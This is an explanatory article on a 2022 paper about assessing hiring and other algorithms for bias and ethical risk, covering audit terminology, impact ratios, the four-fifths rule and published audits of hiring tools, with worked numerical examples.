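# Assessing Algorithms for Bias and Ethical Risk: The 2022 Paper by Hasan, Brown, Davidovic, Lange and Regan

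## The paper and the kinds of review it distinguishes

Broadly, an algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a problem or performing a task. Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts now rely on computer algorithms to help them decide whom to interview, whom to lend to or who may be ill. Many of these algorithms are built with machine learning (software that improves its performance by working through large amounts of data). They can treat one social group worse than another. They can also do harm in less obvious ways, for instance when recruiters misread their scores. A small industry of consultants and auditors has grown up to look for such problems, but in 2022 it still had no accepted standards for the work and no settled names for its services.

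*Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, published in the journal *Digital Society* in September 2022, describes how Hasan, Brown and colleagues carry out these reviews and what they had learned from doing so. All five are academics as well as consultants: Ali Hasan, Shea Brown and Jovana Davidovic at the University of Iowa, Benjamin Lange at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, and Mitt Regan at Georgetown University. The paper grew out of their work for BABL AI, a consultancy that has reviewed algorithms since 2018 and trains companies in what it calls responsible AI. Its *About Us* page lists Brown as founder and chief executive, Davidovic as co-founder and chief ethics officer, and the other three as senior advisors.

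Other researchers had already proposed frameworks for reviewing algorithms, but Hasan and colleagues found almost no accounts of broad reviews written by the people who had conducted them. They name one near exception in a footnote to the published version of *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, a 2022 case study in which Mökander and Floridi observed an outside firm's ethics review of the drug maker AstraZeneca.

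Their own procedure has two features that they had trouble finding in the literature. First, the assessors list possible harms as broadly as they can before ranking them. This makes them less likely to overlook a serious harm because it seemed minor at first, and the ranking still lets them focus their limited time on the most important harms.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of review. An ethical risk assessment examines how the use of an algorithm could harm the rights and interests of the people and groups it affects. A bias assessment is a narrower technical test of whether the algorithm treats social groups differently. Hasan and colleagues observe that many companies seem to regard the bias test as the whole of responsible AI. The paper keeps the two assessments separate but uses each to inform the other. The ethical review identifies which groups and errors to test for, and the test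 results are then used to update the ranking of harms. Hasan and colleagues do not claim to have invented any of this, and say they would not be surprised if other practitioners worked in roughly the same way without having written it up.

The lessons come from four years of paid work for clients in several industries. Hasan and colleagues could not describe real cases because of confidentiality agreements, so their examples are invented, though the central features come from actual assessments. The paper has no dataset. They do not say how many assessments they carried out, whether the clients acted on the advice, or whether anyone affected by the algorithms was better off as a result. They declare that the article is based on their work for BABL AI.

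How much this matters depends on the claim. A reader can judge some of the arguments without data, such as the argument that nobody can sensibly choose which error to measure before knowing whom each error hurts. Other claims are about frequency. Hasan and colleagues say, for example, that the harms to users they came across often stemmed from misunderstandings that clearer communication would have prevented. For claims like this, the reader has only their word. Their experience of doing this work gives their word some weight, but they also have a financial interest because they sell it as a service.

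### Audit, assurance and assessment

The paper takes its terms from *Taxonomy* (Carrier and Brown, 2021), a short guide that the same Brown co-wrote for ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts audit rules for AI systems. Carrier and Brown complained that people in AI ethics were using "audit" for any in-depth review of an algorithm, when in finance the word has a strict meaning that the public has learned to rely on. They judged that most earlier reviews of AI systems, whatever they were called, were at best assessments or consulting.

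Hasan and colleagues distinguish between audits, assurance and assessments. An audit is an independent review of an algorithm against transparent rules or laws, done on behalf of the public or another outside party, and the auditor finds the system either compliant or non-compliant. Assurance is also independent and serves outsiders, but the reviewer may give a score, a grade or a written judgement, and may work from "soft law", meaning principles that are not legally binding. An assessment is a non-independent review that serves the organisation whose algorithm is being reviewed, and is done by the organisation itself or an adviser it hires. The hired adviser is a second party, while an auditor who reports for the benefit of others is a third party.

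Independence here is financial. Carrier and Brown say an auditor may take no money from the organisation it audits except the audit fee, and ForHumanity forbids its licensees to audit and advise the same organisation within twelve months. Auditors are also liable to the people who rely on them. Carrier and Brown cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm effectively bankrupted by its liability over Enron and WorldCom. Advisers run no comparable risk because they don't certify anything.

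The paper's running example is software that reads résumés and ranks the applicants. The maker of such software might want it reviewed.

If the maker commissions an assessment, the advisers find out what the job requires, talk to recruiters and applicants, and look for résumé details (such as a school's name or a hobby) that the software may be using as stand-ins for race or social class. They might compare how the software ranks equally qualified applicants of different genders. Then they recommend changes, perhaps to the software or to the recruiters' training. The maker receives the report and can decide whether anyone else sees it.

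An audit of the same software starts from a rule set by someone else. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditor must compare how the tool treats candidates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the city set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement, CIO Dive reported. An auditor reports any shortfall and leaves the company to fix it.

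For assurance, an independent reviewer might assess the software against the AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. These are too general for a yes-or-no answer, so the reviewer would write a reasoned judgement or give a grade.

The definitions are clear, but not all of the paper's examples of audits clearly fit them. Only the New York law clearly requires an outside auditor. Hasan and colleagues also cite the Algorithmic Accountability Act, an American bill under which companies would carry out impact assessments themselves, which makes these assessments by the paper's own definitions. They cite the European Union's AI Act too, but Brown (2026) notes in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* that the makers of hiring systems may do the checks required by the Act in-house.

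BABL AI has changed its vocabulary since 2022, which can confuse readers who compare the paper with the firm's recent documents. In its *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024), the firm still distinguished its audits from assurance. By 2026 Brown was describing BABL AI as an "independent AI assurance firm" that issues assurance reports under ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use to review matters other than past financial information. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) uses "assurance" for any opinion that an independent practitioner forms on the evidence and that someone else can rely on. This is closer to the usage of Carrier and Brown, who treated audit as one kind of assurance. BABL AI's work is still often an audit in the 2022 sense. For example, in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a platform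 sold by the hiring-software company Harver, BABL AI checks Harver's evidence against fixed criteria and gives a "pass".

### Hiring an adviser or an independent auditor

An organisation that hires an adviser gets a review fitted to its product. The two sides can work together openly, and the adviser can say what to fix and how, including problems that no law covers. In the résumé example, an adviser who watches recruiters at work may discover that they treat a middling score as a rejection. An auditor whose only task was to compare men's and women's scores would have no reason to observe how recruiters use them.

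Hasan and colleagues concede that an assessment does not give the public the guarantee of independence and objectivity that an audit gives, even when the client publishes the report. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether the software was fair has little reason to trust a review that the software's maker commissioned and helped to shape. An audit's fixed criteria protect against that kind of influence, but the auditor may overlook whatever the criteria leave out.

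In 2022 Hasan and colleagues concluded that second-party assessments were the main means of examining the social effects of algorithms, chiefly because few laws dealt specifically with algorithms, hardly any criteria were settled, and they expected regulation to develop unevenly. Advisers can start work without the rules that an audit requires, and can prepare clients for rules that are still on the way. New York City, for example, passed its law in 2021 but proposed the first version of the detailed rules only in September 2022, the month the paper appeared. Hasan and colleagues also expected assessments to stay useful once audits became routine, since advisers can help a client prepare for an audit or build on its results, and their findings can help others write better audit criteria.

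This argument has a gap. A shortage of law explains why there were few audits, but by the paper's own definitions assurance does not need law. An independent reviewer could have used soft standards such as the OECD's, which already existed. Hasan and colleagues partly answer this by saying that such standards are harder to apply objectively and consistently, and later experience supports them to some extent. Brown reports that when the European Union required independent audits of very large online platforms, the auditors coped with questions about procedure but struggled to assess the behaviour of the algorithms themselves. Even with a law in force, they had few criteria for assessing that behaviour, and each firm had to develop its own.

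The authors' commercial interest matters more for this conclusion than for any other in the paper, because BABL AI sold the kind of review they found to be the main one available. BABL AI still sells such reviews. Its *Responsible AI Consulting* offers a risk or impact assessment paired with a bias assessment, alongside the firm's independent audits. Readers can easily check the paper's description of the law in 2022 without having to trust the authors. But the paper gives no evidence that assessments reduce harm, which it would need to support its stronger claim that broad ethical assessments are "absolutely critical" and that no organisation should treat them as optional.

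### The basic measures

Advisers and auditors who test for bias use the same few rates. Suppose the résumé software ranks 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and recommends the top 75 for interview. Half of each group is qualified.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 15 of 50 = 30% | 25 of 50 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 5 of 50 = 10% | 10 of 50 = 20% |
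| Selection rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 35 of 100 = 35% |
| Scoring rate | 56 of 100 = 56% | 44 of 100 = 44% |
| Impact ratio from selection rates | 1.00 | 0.35 ÷ 0.40 = 0.88 |
| Impact ratio from scoring rates | 1.00 | 0.44 ÷ 0.56 = 0.79 |

The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the software wrongly turns down, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it wrongly passes. Both can be calculated only if someone has independently established who is qualified, which the other measures do not require. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, here a recommendation for interview. Its scoring rate is the share who score above the median for all applicants, which is useful when a tool gives scores but has no pass mark. The impact ratio is a group's selection or scoring rate divided by that of the group with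 the highest rate.

Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination, not proof of it. Brown describes it as the point at which closer scrutiny begins. In the example, group B's impact ratio is above 0.80 for selection rates and just below it for scoring rates, even though the applicants and software are the same. Neither ratio shows that the software rejects half of B's qualified applicants but under a third of A's. Much of this difference doesn't show up in the selection rates because the software also passes twice as many unqualified applicants from group B as from group A. If it had passed only five of them, as it did for group A, B's selection rate would have been 30% and its impact ratio 0.75.

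The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines, and its official standing is now in doubt. In 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission has said that rescinding them would not affect how other agencies apply them, the National Law Review reported. Auditors in New York City would still calculate the impact ratio, because the city defines it in its own rules.

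## Setting the scope and ranking the possible harms

Hasan and colleagues start an assessment by agreeing with the client on which algorithms and datasets to examine, how much of the client's own testing they can reuse, and which parts of the results, if any, the client will publish. They also make a first guess at which errors to measure. Then they carry out the ethical risk assessment. If it turns up harms that nobody had planned to test for, they recommend extra tests or reporting and discuss these with the client. Once both sides agree, they freeze the scope of the bias assessment and the report before running any bias tests.

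Suppose the maker of the résumé software asks for a test comparing men and women. While interviewing applicants, the assessors learn that many are returning to work after years of caring for children. They propose a further test comparing résumés that differ only in a career break. The maker agrees, and the list of tests is then final.

Hasan and colleagues explain the freeze only briefly, as a way to keep some independence, but the reasons are easy to infer. The client is paying for the review and, without a freeze, could ask the assessors to leave out a result it disliked or replace it with a measure on which the software looked better. Assessors could also fool themselves by trying one measure after another until one gave a clear result. Fixing the list of tests beforehand guards against both problems because nobody knows yet which tests will produce embarrassing results.

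The freeze does not prevent earlier pressure. The client must agree to each added test, and Hasan and colleagues do not say what they do if the client refuses.

Freezing the scope also has a drawback when testing reveals a new risk. Say the career-break test finds nothing, but the assessors notice that the software puts nearly everyone with a foreign degree near the bottom. Under the freeze, they can't add a test for this to the current report. They can presumably still warn the client, but people who read the published results wouldn't find out. This could happen fairly often, because the assessors fix the scope before they have any test results.

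A looser rule that allowed additions to the scope but no deletions, and required the team to record the date and reason for each addition, might keep most of the protection. Hasan and colleagues already take a similar approach to test datasets, which their team can change after testing has begun if it repeats and documents its deliberation.

### Listing the harms

The ethical risk assessment has two stages. In the first, the assessors only collect possible harms. They draw up a preliminary list from academic work on similar technology and press reports of people's experiences with the product, then add to it by talking to customers, end users, designers, developers and support teams.

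Hasan and colleagues define harm broadly, to include injury to body or mind, loss of property, violations of moral rights such as privacy and fair treatment (whether or not the law protects them), and damage to trust between the people involved. A stakeholder is any person, group or organisation whose rights or interests the use of the algorithm could affect, including society at large. The people the algorithm evaluates usually face the largest and most direct risks, and the risks to everyone else mostly follow from theirs. A vendor's risk of a lawsuit, for example, depends largely on what its software does to applicants. But Hasan and colleagues tell assessors not to assume this and to look for separate risks to other stakeholders.

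Stakeholders can help assessors identify harms, as when an applicant describes a confusing step in the application. Assessors can also use a known weakness in the software to identify overlooked stakeholders. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is poor at recognising small bodies, or at tracking them once they pass behind a parked vehicle. Knowing this, assessors would add children and cyclists to the list of stakeholders.

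The method depends on what people already know or suspect. Press reports and interviews work well for finding harms that someone has noticed, but a rejected applicant rarely knows why the software turned her down, so she usually can't report that it misread her résumé.

### Ranking the harms

In the second stage, the assessors trace each harm to the product feature that mainly causes it and ask how much the product needs that feature. If the résumé software uses hobbies, and hobbies mostly reveal social class, the maker can probably drop them and lose little. Work history may also put some applicants at a disadvantage, but the software can hardly rank anyone without it, so the maker has to find another remedy.

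The assessors then estimate each harm's magnitude and likelihood, and multiply the two to get an expected harm. They do the same for the closest alternative without AI. A harm moves up the ranking if the algorithm makes it worse than the alternative would.

Suppose that the résumé software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants overall, while human screeners wrongly reject 15% of qualified applicants in every group. In this invented example, the assessors give a wrongful rejection a magnitude of 4. One group makes up 20% of all applicants and 20% of the qualified ones, and the software wrongly rejects 20% of that group's qualified applicants.

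| Qualified applicants | Software wrongly rejects | Humans wrongly reject | Expected harm, software | Expected harm, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 150 (15%) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The group, 200 | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Everyone else, 800 | 60 (7.5%) | 120 (15%) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Overall, the software does less harm than the humans, but members of the group are worse off with it, and everyone else gets all of the benefit. An assessor who calculated only the first row would rank wrongful rejection low.

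Hasan and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars. These cars might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, which would make physical injury a less significant risk. But if the injuries fell more heavily on people of colour or on certain neighbourhoods than injuries from ordinary cars do, assessors should still count the harm as significant.

This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't follow from the multiplication. Suppose the software wrongly rejected 12% of the group instead of 20%. The group's expected harm would be 0.48, still below the 0.6 for human screeners, so every group would be better off with the software. But the software would introduce a gap between groups that did not exist with human screeners. By the reasoning of the car example, this gap is significant, but assessors could not tell that from the expected-harm figures alone. They have to compare the groups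 separately and decide how much a new inequality matters when every group gains.

A more basic problem is that Hasan and colleagues give no scale for the magnitudes, so it is unclear whether a harm of 4 is twice as bad as a harm of 2 or just worse. If it is just worse, multiplying magnitude by likelihood can put harms in the wrong order. Suppose a wrongful rejection has magnitude 4 and a likelihood of 10%, and anxiety about being judged by software has magnitude 1 and a likelihood of 50%. The expected harms are 0.4 and 0.5, so anxiety ranks first. If the assessors instead decide that losing a chance at a job is ten times as bad as the anxiety, the expected harms are 1.0 and 0.5, and rejection ranks first. The ranking changes even though both sets of ratings treat rejection as the worse harm. The likelihoods are also uncertain, since before the bias tests nobody knows that the software rejects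 20% of one group.

The choice of alternative can matter even more. A careful hiring panel might wrongly reject only 8% of qualified applicants, for an expected harm of 0.32, so the software, at 0.4, would look worse. A rushed recruiter who reads 200 of 2,000 applications and ignores the rest passes over about 90% of the qualified people, for an expected harm of at least 3.6. The "closest relevant AI-free alternative" depends on what the employer would really do without the software, and the software's maker has an obvious interest in choosing the rushed recruiter. Comparing only with alternatives that use no AI also leaves out better software, though the search for features that the maker could drop partly makes up for this.

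In its later audits, BABL AI required more of this reasoning in writing. In 2023 the firm audited pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. BABL AI required pymetrics to have assessed its risks from the perspectives of several stakeholders and along several dimensions, such as likelihood and severity. Under the 2025 audit's criteria, reproduced in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, each risk must have a severity score, a probability score and a priority level, and the company must justify how it sets priorities. Neither audit sets a scale for rating risks or requires a comparison with hiring without AI.

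### The relevancy matrix of 2021

Three of the five authors, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, had earlier proposed a method without multiplication in *The algorithm audit* (2021). It starts with a list of each stakeholder's interests and a list of thirteen features of the algorithm, which they call metrics, including accuracy, societal bias, explainability and data security. The assessors score the algorithm on each metric in words, categories or numbers. Then they fill in a relevancy matrix, which records how much a poor score on each metric would threaten each interest.

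Their example is software that grades student essays, with two of the students' interests and two metrics:

| Student's interest | Relevance of societal bias | Relevance of transparency about data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

Biased grading has little effect on a student's privacy, but secrecy about what happens to the essays matters a great deal. Brown and colleagues explain the less obvious "medium" rating by reasoning that the vendor might use students' essays to update the software, which could compound an existing bias.

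Each combination of interest and metric gets two scores, one for performance and one for relevance, and the assessors look for combinations with low performance and high relevance. If the essay software scored badly on societal bias, they would find one for non-discrimination but not for privacy. Brown and colleagues want the assessors to fill in the matrix without looking at the test results, so that different people can do the two jobs and nobody counts the same problem twice. In a 2021 blog post about the article, Brown adds that separating the two jobs forces an auditor to consider each stakeholder explicitly.

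Because the matrix keeps the two scores separate, a reader can see whether a concern comes from bad performance or high stakes. A single figure such as 0.4 hides this. The matrix also does not treat "high" as an exact multiple of "low". But it does not estimate how often a harm will occur or compare the algorithm with an alternative. The matrix flags essay software with a poor bias score even if the teachers it replaces are more biased. The 2022 method is better for making that comparison, and an assessor could reasonably use the matrix to find the serious concerns and the 2022 method to rank them. Brown and colleagues called their framework a sketch and said the scoring needed standardised rubrics, which the 2022 paper did not supply.

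### How a scope can hide harm

Neither method helps if averaging results across the agreed scope hides the harm. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of pymetrics that researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities released in May 2026. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

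For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random profiles in its database. The model scores every applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. Positions received 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.525 ÷ 0.583, or 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. The company's researchers had earlier pooled the data in the same way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

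Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the false alarms that come from running hundreds of tests. They found it against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883. Some of these positions were popular, and together they received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives these percentages as shares of applicants, but the paper reports that 31% of Black and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position. Had the models recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most favoured group,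 about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone through.

Stanford HAI explains the discrepancy with the case of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for finance jobs. With invented figures it looks like this:

| Jobs | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Impact ratio, Black | Impact ratio, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
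| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both kinds of job fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled ratios are perfect. The real data were less symmetrical, with Bommasani and colleagues finding adverse impact against white applicants in only four positions. Pooling therefore seems to have hidden the bad positions mostly by averaging them with many milder ones.

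BABL AI's 2023 audit of pymetrics also pooled data. It covered applications from 2022, the last year of the Stanford data, to employers with a presence in New York City. BABL AI reported impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and passed the company on every section. This was an audit under New York's rules, which allow pooling, rather than an assessment. The text of the rules hosted by American Legal Publishing includes an example in which a vendor provides data from multiple employers. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) confirms that an audit may use such data. An employer may rely on the result if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

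The 2023 audit still poses a problem for the 2022 paper. The audit's criteria required a risk assessment, defined in the paper's own words, and pymetrics had done one, yet the published figures were pooled across jobs. People apply for particular jobs, so an assessor who asked who gets hurt, and by which decision, had good reason to want figures for each job, but the audit summary contains none. The 2025 audit also pooled its figures, and this time Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any group large enough to compare. The Stanford data stop in 2022, so they can't show whether results for individual positions had improved by 2025.

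An earlier review had an even narrower scope. According to *Algorithm Audits*, a team led by Christo Wilson at Northeastern University audited pymetrics in 2020, mainly to check whether its code applied the four-fifths rule as the company's documents described. Bommasani and colleagues report that pymetrics funded this work, and that the seven models Wilson's team inspected had to avoid adverse impact during training. Both findings can be true, because a model may satisfy the rule on the people in its training data and break it on the people who later apply. It is unknown whether this happened. Stanford University (2026) quotes Dan Jurafsky, one of the study's authors, as saying that the researchers do not know what causes the disparities.

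The study is limited because about 60% of the applicants did not state their race. The researchers also had no independent measure of who was qualified, so they can't say how many rejections were mistakes, and they don't know whom the employers hired. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported for *Fortune* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Splitting the data by position left more than half of the positions with too few applicants of known race to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. An assessor who wants results for each job has to settle this with the client before the freeze, while there is still time to collect more data.

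Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that no single employer's records would show. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the average, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Part of the explanation may be that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so the four applications are not fully independent. Some of these people may also have been poor candidates for all four jobs, which the researchers could not check. An assessor working for one employer would see only one rejection per person. An assessor working for the vendor, which had all the records, would have found the pattern only if the agreed scope extended across its clients.

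## Testing for bias: data and metrics

Nobody can test an algorithm for everything, so Hasan and colleagues base most of their tests on the ranked list of harms. They use it to decide which groups to compare, which errors to count and which details of the data to vary.

In the paper's résumé example, if wrongful rejection is high on the list, the assessors compare false negative rates across groups. For jobs in engineering or medicine, they would also worry about false positives, since an unqualified surgeon can seriously harm patients. If the list includes class or race bias, they look for proxies, such as a school's name, that can stand in for class or race.

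Hasan and colleagues suggest comparing applicants whose applications are identical except for a trait such as gender, or applicants who are equally qualified. The two tests can find different problems. If assessors copy a résumé and change only the first name, from a typical man's name to a typical woman's, a change in ranking shows that the software is reacting to the name. But both copies list the same college and hobbies, so this test can't reveal a penalty for having attended a women's college. Comparing real men and women with equal qualifications could reveal it, but the assessors would first have to decide which applicants are equally qualified.

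The assessors then use the test results to revise the ranking of harms, which Hasan and colleagues regard as unfinished until the tests are done. Suppose the assessors had guessed that the software wrongly rejects 10% of one group's qualified applicants, and the test finds 20%. With the magnitude of 4 used earlier, the expected harm to that group doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The figure for human screeners is 0.6, so the software had looked better than they did for that group and now looks worse.

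A harm can also move down the list after testing. Applicants may complain that the software penalises career breaks, but a test may find no such effect. Their anxiety is still a harm, and the remedy is a clearer explanation of the software rather than a better algorithm. Assessors should be reassured by such a result only if the data were good enough for the test to detect an effect.

### What the test data must be like

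Hasan and colleagues want test data that mimic, as far as possible, the conditions in which the client uses the algorithm. The people in the data should have reported their own race, gender and other attributes, and assessors should be able to combine these to examine results for Black women as well as for women and for Black applicants. The data should also include enough cases with high ethical stakes to give statistically significant results. For example, 10,000 résumés are little use for testing how an algorithm treats career breaks if only a dozen of the applicants took one.

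Ideally the assessors would use real résumés from the kind of people who apply for the job, because invented résumés can differ from real ones in subtle ways. Small vendors and startups often can't supply real résumés with demographic labels. Hasan and colleagues advise assessors then to narrow down the likely failures, link each one to a risk and create artificial data to test for it. Brown wrote in 2026 that most vendors come to BABL AI with little or no demographic data.

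Test data also need a "ground truth", an independent and reliable record of the right answers. Nobody can tell how well an algorithm detects a disease without another way of finding out who has it. For résumés, the obvious record of who is qualified is past managers' ratings, but these may be biased too. Suppose a group has 100 truly qualified applicants, but managers rated 20 of them as unqualified, and software trained on such ratings rejects those 20 and another 8. An assessor who trusts the ratings will find that the software wrongly rejected 8 of 80 qualified applicants, or 10%, when it actually rejected 28 of 100, or 28%.

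The demographic labels also need a ground truth. Hasan and colleagues think people are usually best placed to state their own race and gender, but they warn that collecting this information puts privacy at risk and that companies may use it in ways people did not expect.

The team finalizes its dataset before testing begins, because anyone who had seen the results would know which record to question to change them. In a small dataset, a single record can decide the result. If half of the men and 8 of 20 women pass, the impact ratio is exactly 0.80. Removing one woman who passed lowers it to 0.74, while removing one who failed raises it to 0.84.

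Hasan and colleagues recommend that different people assemble the data and run the tests. Their own team was too small for this, so they discussed, approved and fixed each dataset before testing, and could change it later only by repeating the discussion and documenting it. This is weaker protection than separating the roles, because the people who approve a change may already know how it will affect the result, and a written record deters them only if they expect someone to read it.

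Fixing the data is not enough if the choice of groups and metrics stays open. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how someone can keep one metric and try different groups until a gap appears or disappears, or switch metrics until one gives a convenient answer. The first is a form of p-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. The freeze on the assessment's scope guards against both if the agreed scope names the groups and metrics.

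### How the metric decides the finding

Suppose a tool screens 200 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group is qualified.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants passed | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |

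The tool passes both groups at the same rate, so its impact ratio is 1, but it is twice as likely to turn away a qualified applicant from group B as one from group A. As in the earlier example with 75 interview places, the impact ratio doesn't show this difference because the tool also passes more unqualified people from group B. If a later interview removed everyone unqualified, 80 people from group A and 60 from group B would remain, a ratio of 0.75.

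A tool can also have equal error rates and still fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose its error rates are 20% for both groups, but only 60 of group B's 200 applicants are qualified. It passes 100 people from group A and 76 from group B, so the impact ratio is 0.76, below the required 0.8. Whether this is unfair depends on why fewer of group B's applicants are qualified and whether the employer defines "qualified" sensibly. Assessors can't determine this from a metric. They need to understand the job and the harm they are most worried about, which is why Hasan and colleagues revisit the metrics after the ethical review.

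New York City requires its auditors to use the impact ratio. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) accepts the practical reason for this requirement, that the ratio can be calculated without a record of who was qualified. But the paper calls the ratio limited and misleading as a test of fairness, and recommends counterfactual analysis, in which the tester changes an attribute and checks whether the output changes.

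Some vendors could report more. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), who all work for Eightfold, compared several large language models with the Match Score, which the company sells to rate how well a candidate suits a job. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, and reported accuracy as well as impact ratios. BABL AI's published audits of the same product give no accuracy figures. However, overall accuracy would hide the problem in the table above. That tool is right for 70% of all applicants, but for 80% of one group and 60% of the other.

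### Tied scores and the median

For tools that give scores, the city requires the scoring rate, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) counts only people "above the sample's median score". In its worked example, exactly 84 of 168 applicants score above the median. This is possible only if the median falls between two different scores, so the example doesn't show how to handle ties at the median.

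Ties can decide the result. Here are two groups of equal size:

| Share of each group scoring | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Exactly at the median | 30% | 38% | – |
| At or above the median | 70% | 68% | 0.97 |

The same scores fail the four-fifths rule if the auditor counts only those above the median, and pass easily if the auditor also counts those exactly at it. Including ties tends to raise the ratio, because it raises both rates and makes the same gap proportionally smaller. But it can also lower the ratio. If 30% of each group scored above the median, and 40% of group A but 20% of group B scored exactly at it, including ties would lower the ratio from 1.00 to 0.71.

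BABL AI's reports vary between "above" and "at or above". The firm's 2023 criteria for Eightfold's Matching Model, which produces the Match Score, used the city's word "above", as did the definition in its 2025 report on the model. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) defines the rate in the next audit as "at or above", but explains the results with "above". BABL AI's June 2026 report on another Eightfold product, AI Interviewer, uses "at or above" in the findings and quotes the city's "above" in the glossary.

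Both products produce many tied scores. The Match Score runs from zero to five stars in half-star steps, so tens of millions of applications share eleven possible scores. AI Interviewer averages several ratings, which should spread the scores out more, yet 72.6% of its 2,880 real candidates scored at or above the median. At most half of any sample can score strictly above its median, so at least 22% of these candidates must have scored exactly the median. The published tables don't give the rates for scoring strictly above the median, so readers can't calculate the ratio as the city defines it.

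The 2025 report is puzzling for the same reason. Its scoring rates, which are supposed to count only scores above the median, are 62.4% for women and 59.9% for men. Either the rates include ties, or the median comes from a larger pool in which applicants of unknown gender scored lower. The report also gives men an impact ratio of 0.932, although its own rates give 0.96. This error is surprising in a table that an auditor has checked, but it doesn't affect the four-fifths comparison because both figures are well above 0.80.

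However an auditor counts ties, a recruiter may use a cut-off far from the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), of the London firm Holistic AI, show why this matters in *Local Law 144*. They imagine two groups with the same average score, one tightly bunched around it and the other spread out. If the average is 50 and the standard deviations are 5 and 15, the impact ratio at the median is 1.00. A recruiter who interviews only people scoring above 60 selects about 25% of the spread-out group and 2% of the bunched one, a ratio of 0.09. With a cut-off of 40, the spread-out group does worse, with a ratio of 0.77.

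Filippi and colleagues found the same problem in real data from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models, using a pass mark of 50 out of 100. They tested each model for gender and ethnicity bias, for a total of 20 comparisons. In four of these, testing at the median and testing at the real pass mark gave different results on whether a group's ratio was below 0.80. In three of those four, only the test at the real pass mark showed a ratio below 0.80. They propose averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.80. An assessor who knows the client's real cut-off can test at that cut-off instead, which is simpler.

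### The data behind three published audits

Three of BABL AI's published audits relied on very different data for race. BABL AI passed all three products.

| | Matching Model, March 2026 | AI Interviewer, June 2026 | HackerRank image analysis, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases for race | 15.5 million real applications | 1,666 artificial interviews | 28,000 public photographs, according to the results table |
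| Source of race labels | Applicants' own declarations | Names chosen to suggest a race | Crowd workers' judgement of faces |
| Lowest impact ratio for race | 0.938 | 0.963 | 1.000 |

The Matching Model comes closest to the paper's requirements. It uses real data with self-declared labels, and even the smallest racial group has over 46,000 records. Eightfold reports that 62.8% of women and 60.5% of men scored at or above the median, an impact ratio of 0.962. Among combinations of gender and race, the lowest ratios are 0.880 for Asian women and 0.882 for white men. This is good evidence against a large overall gap around the median among people whose gender and race Eightfold knew.

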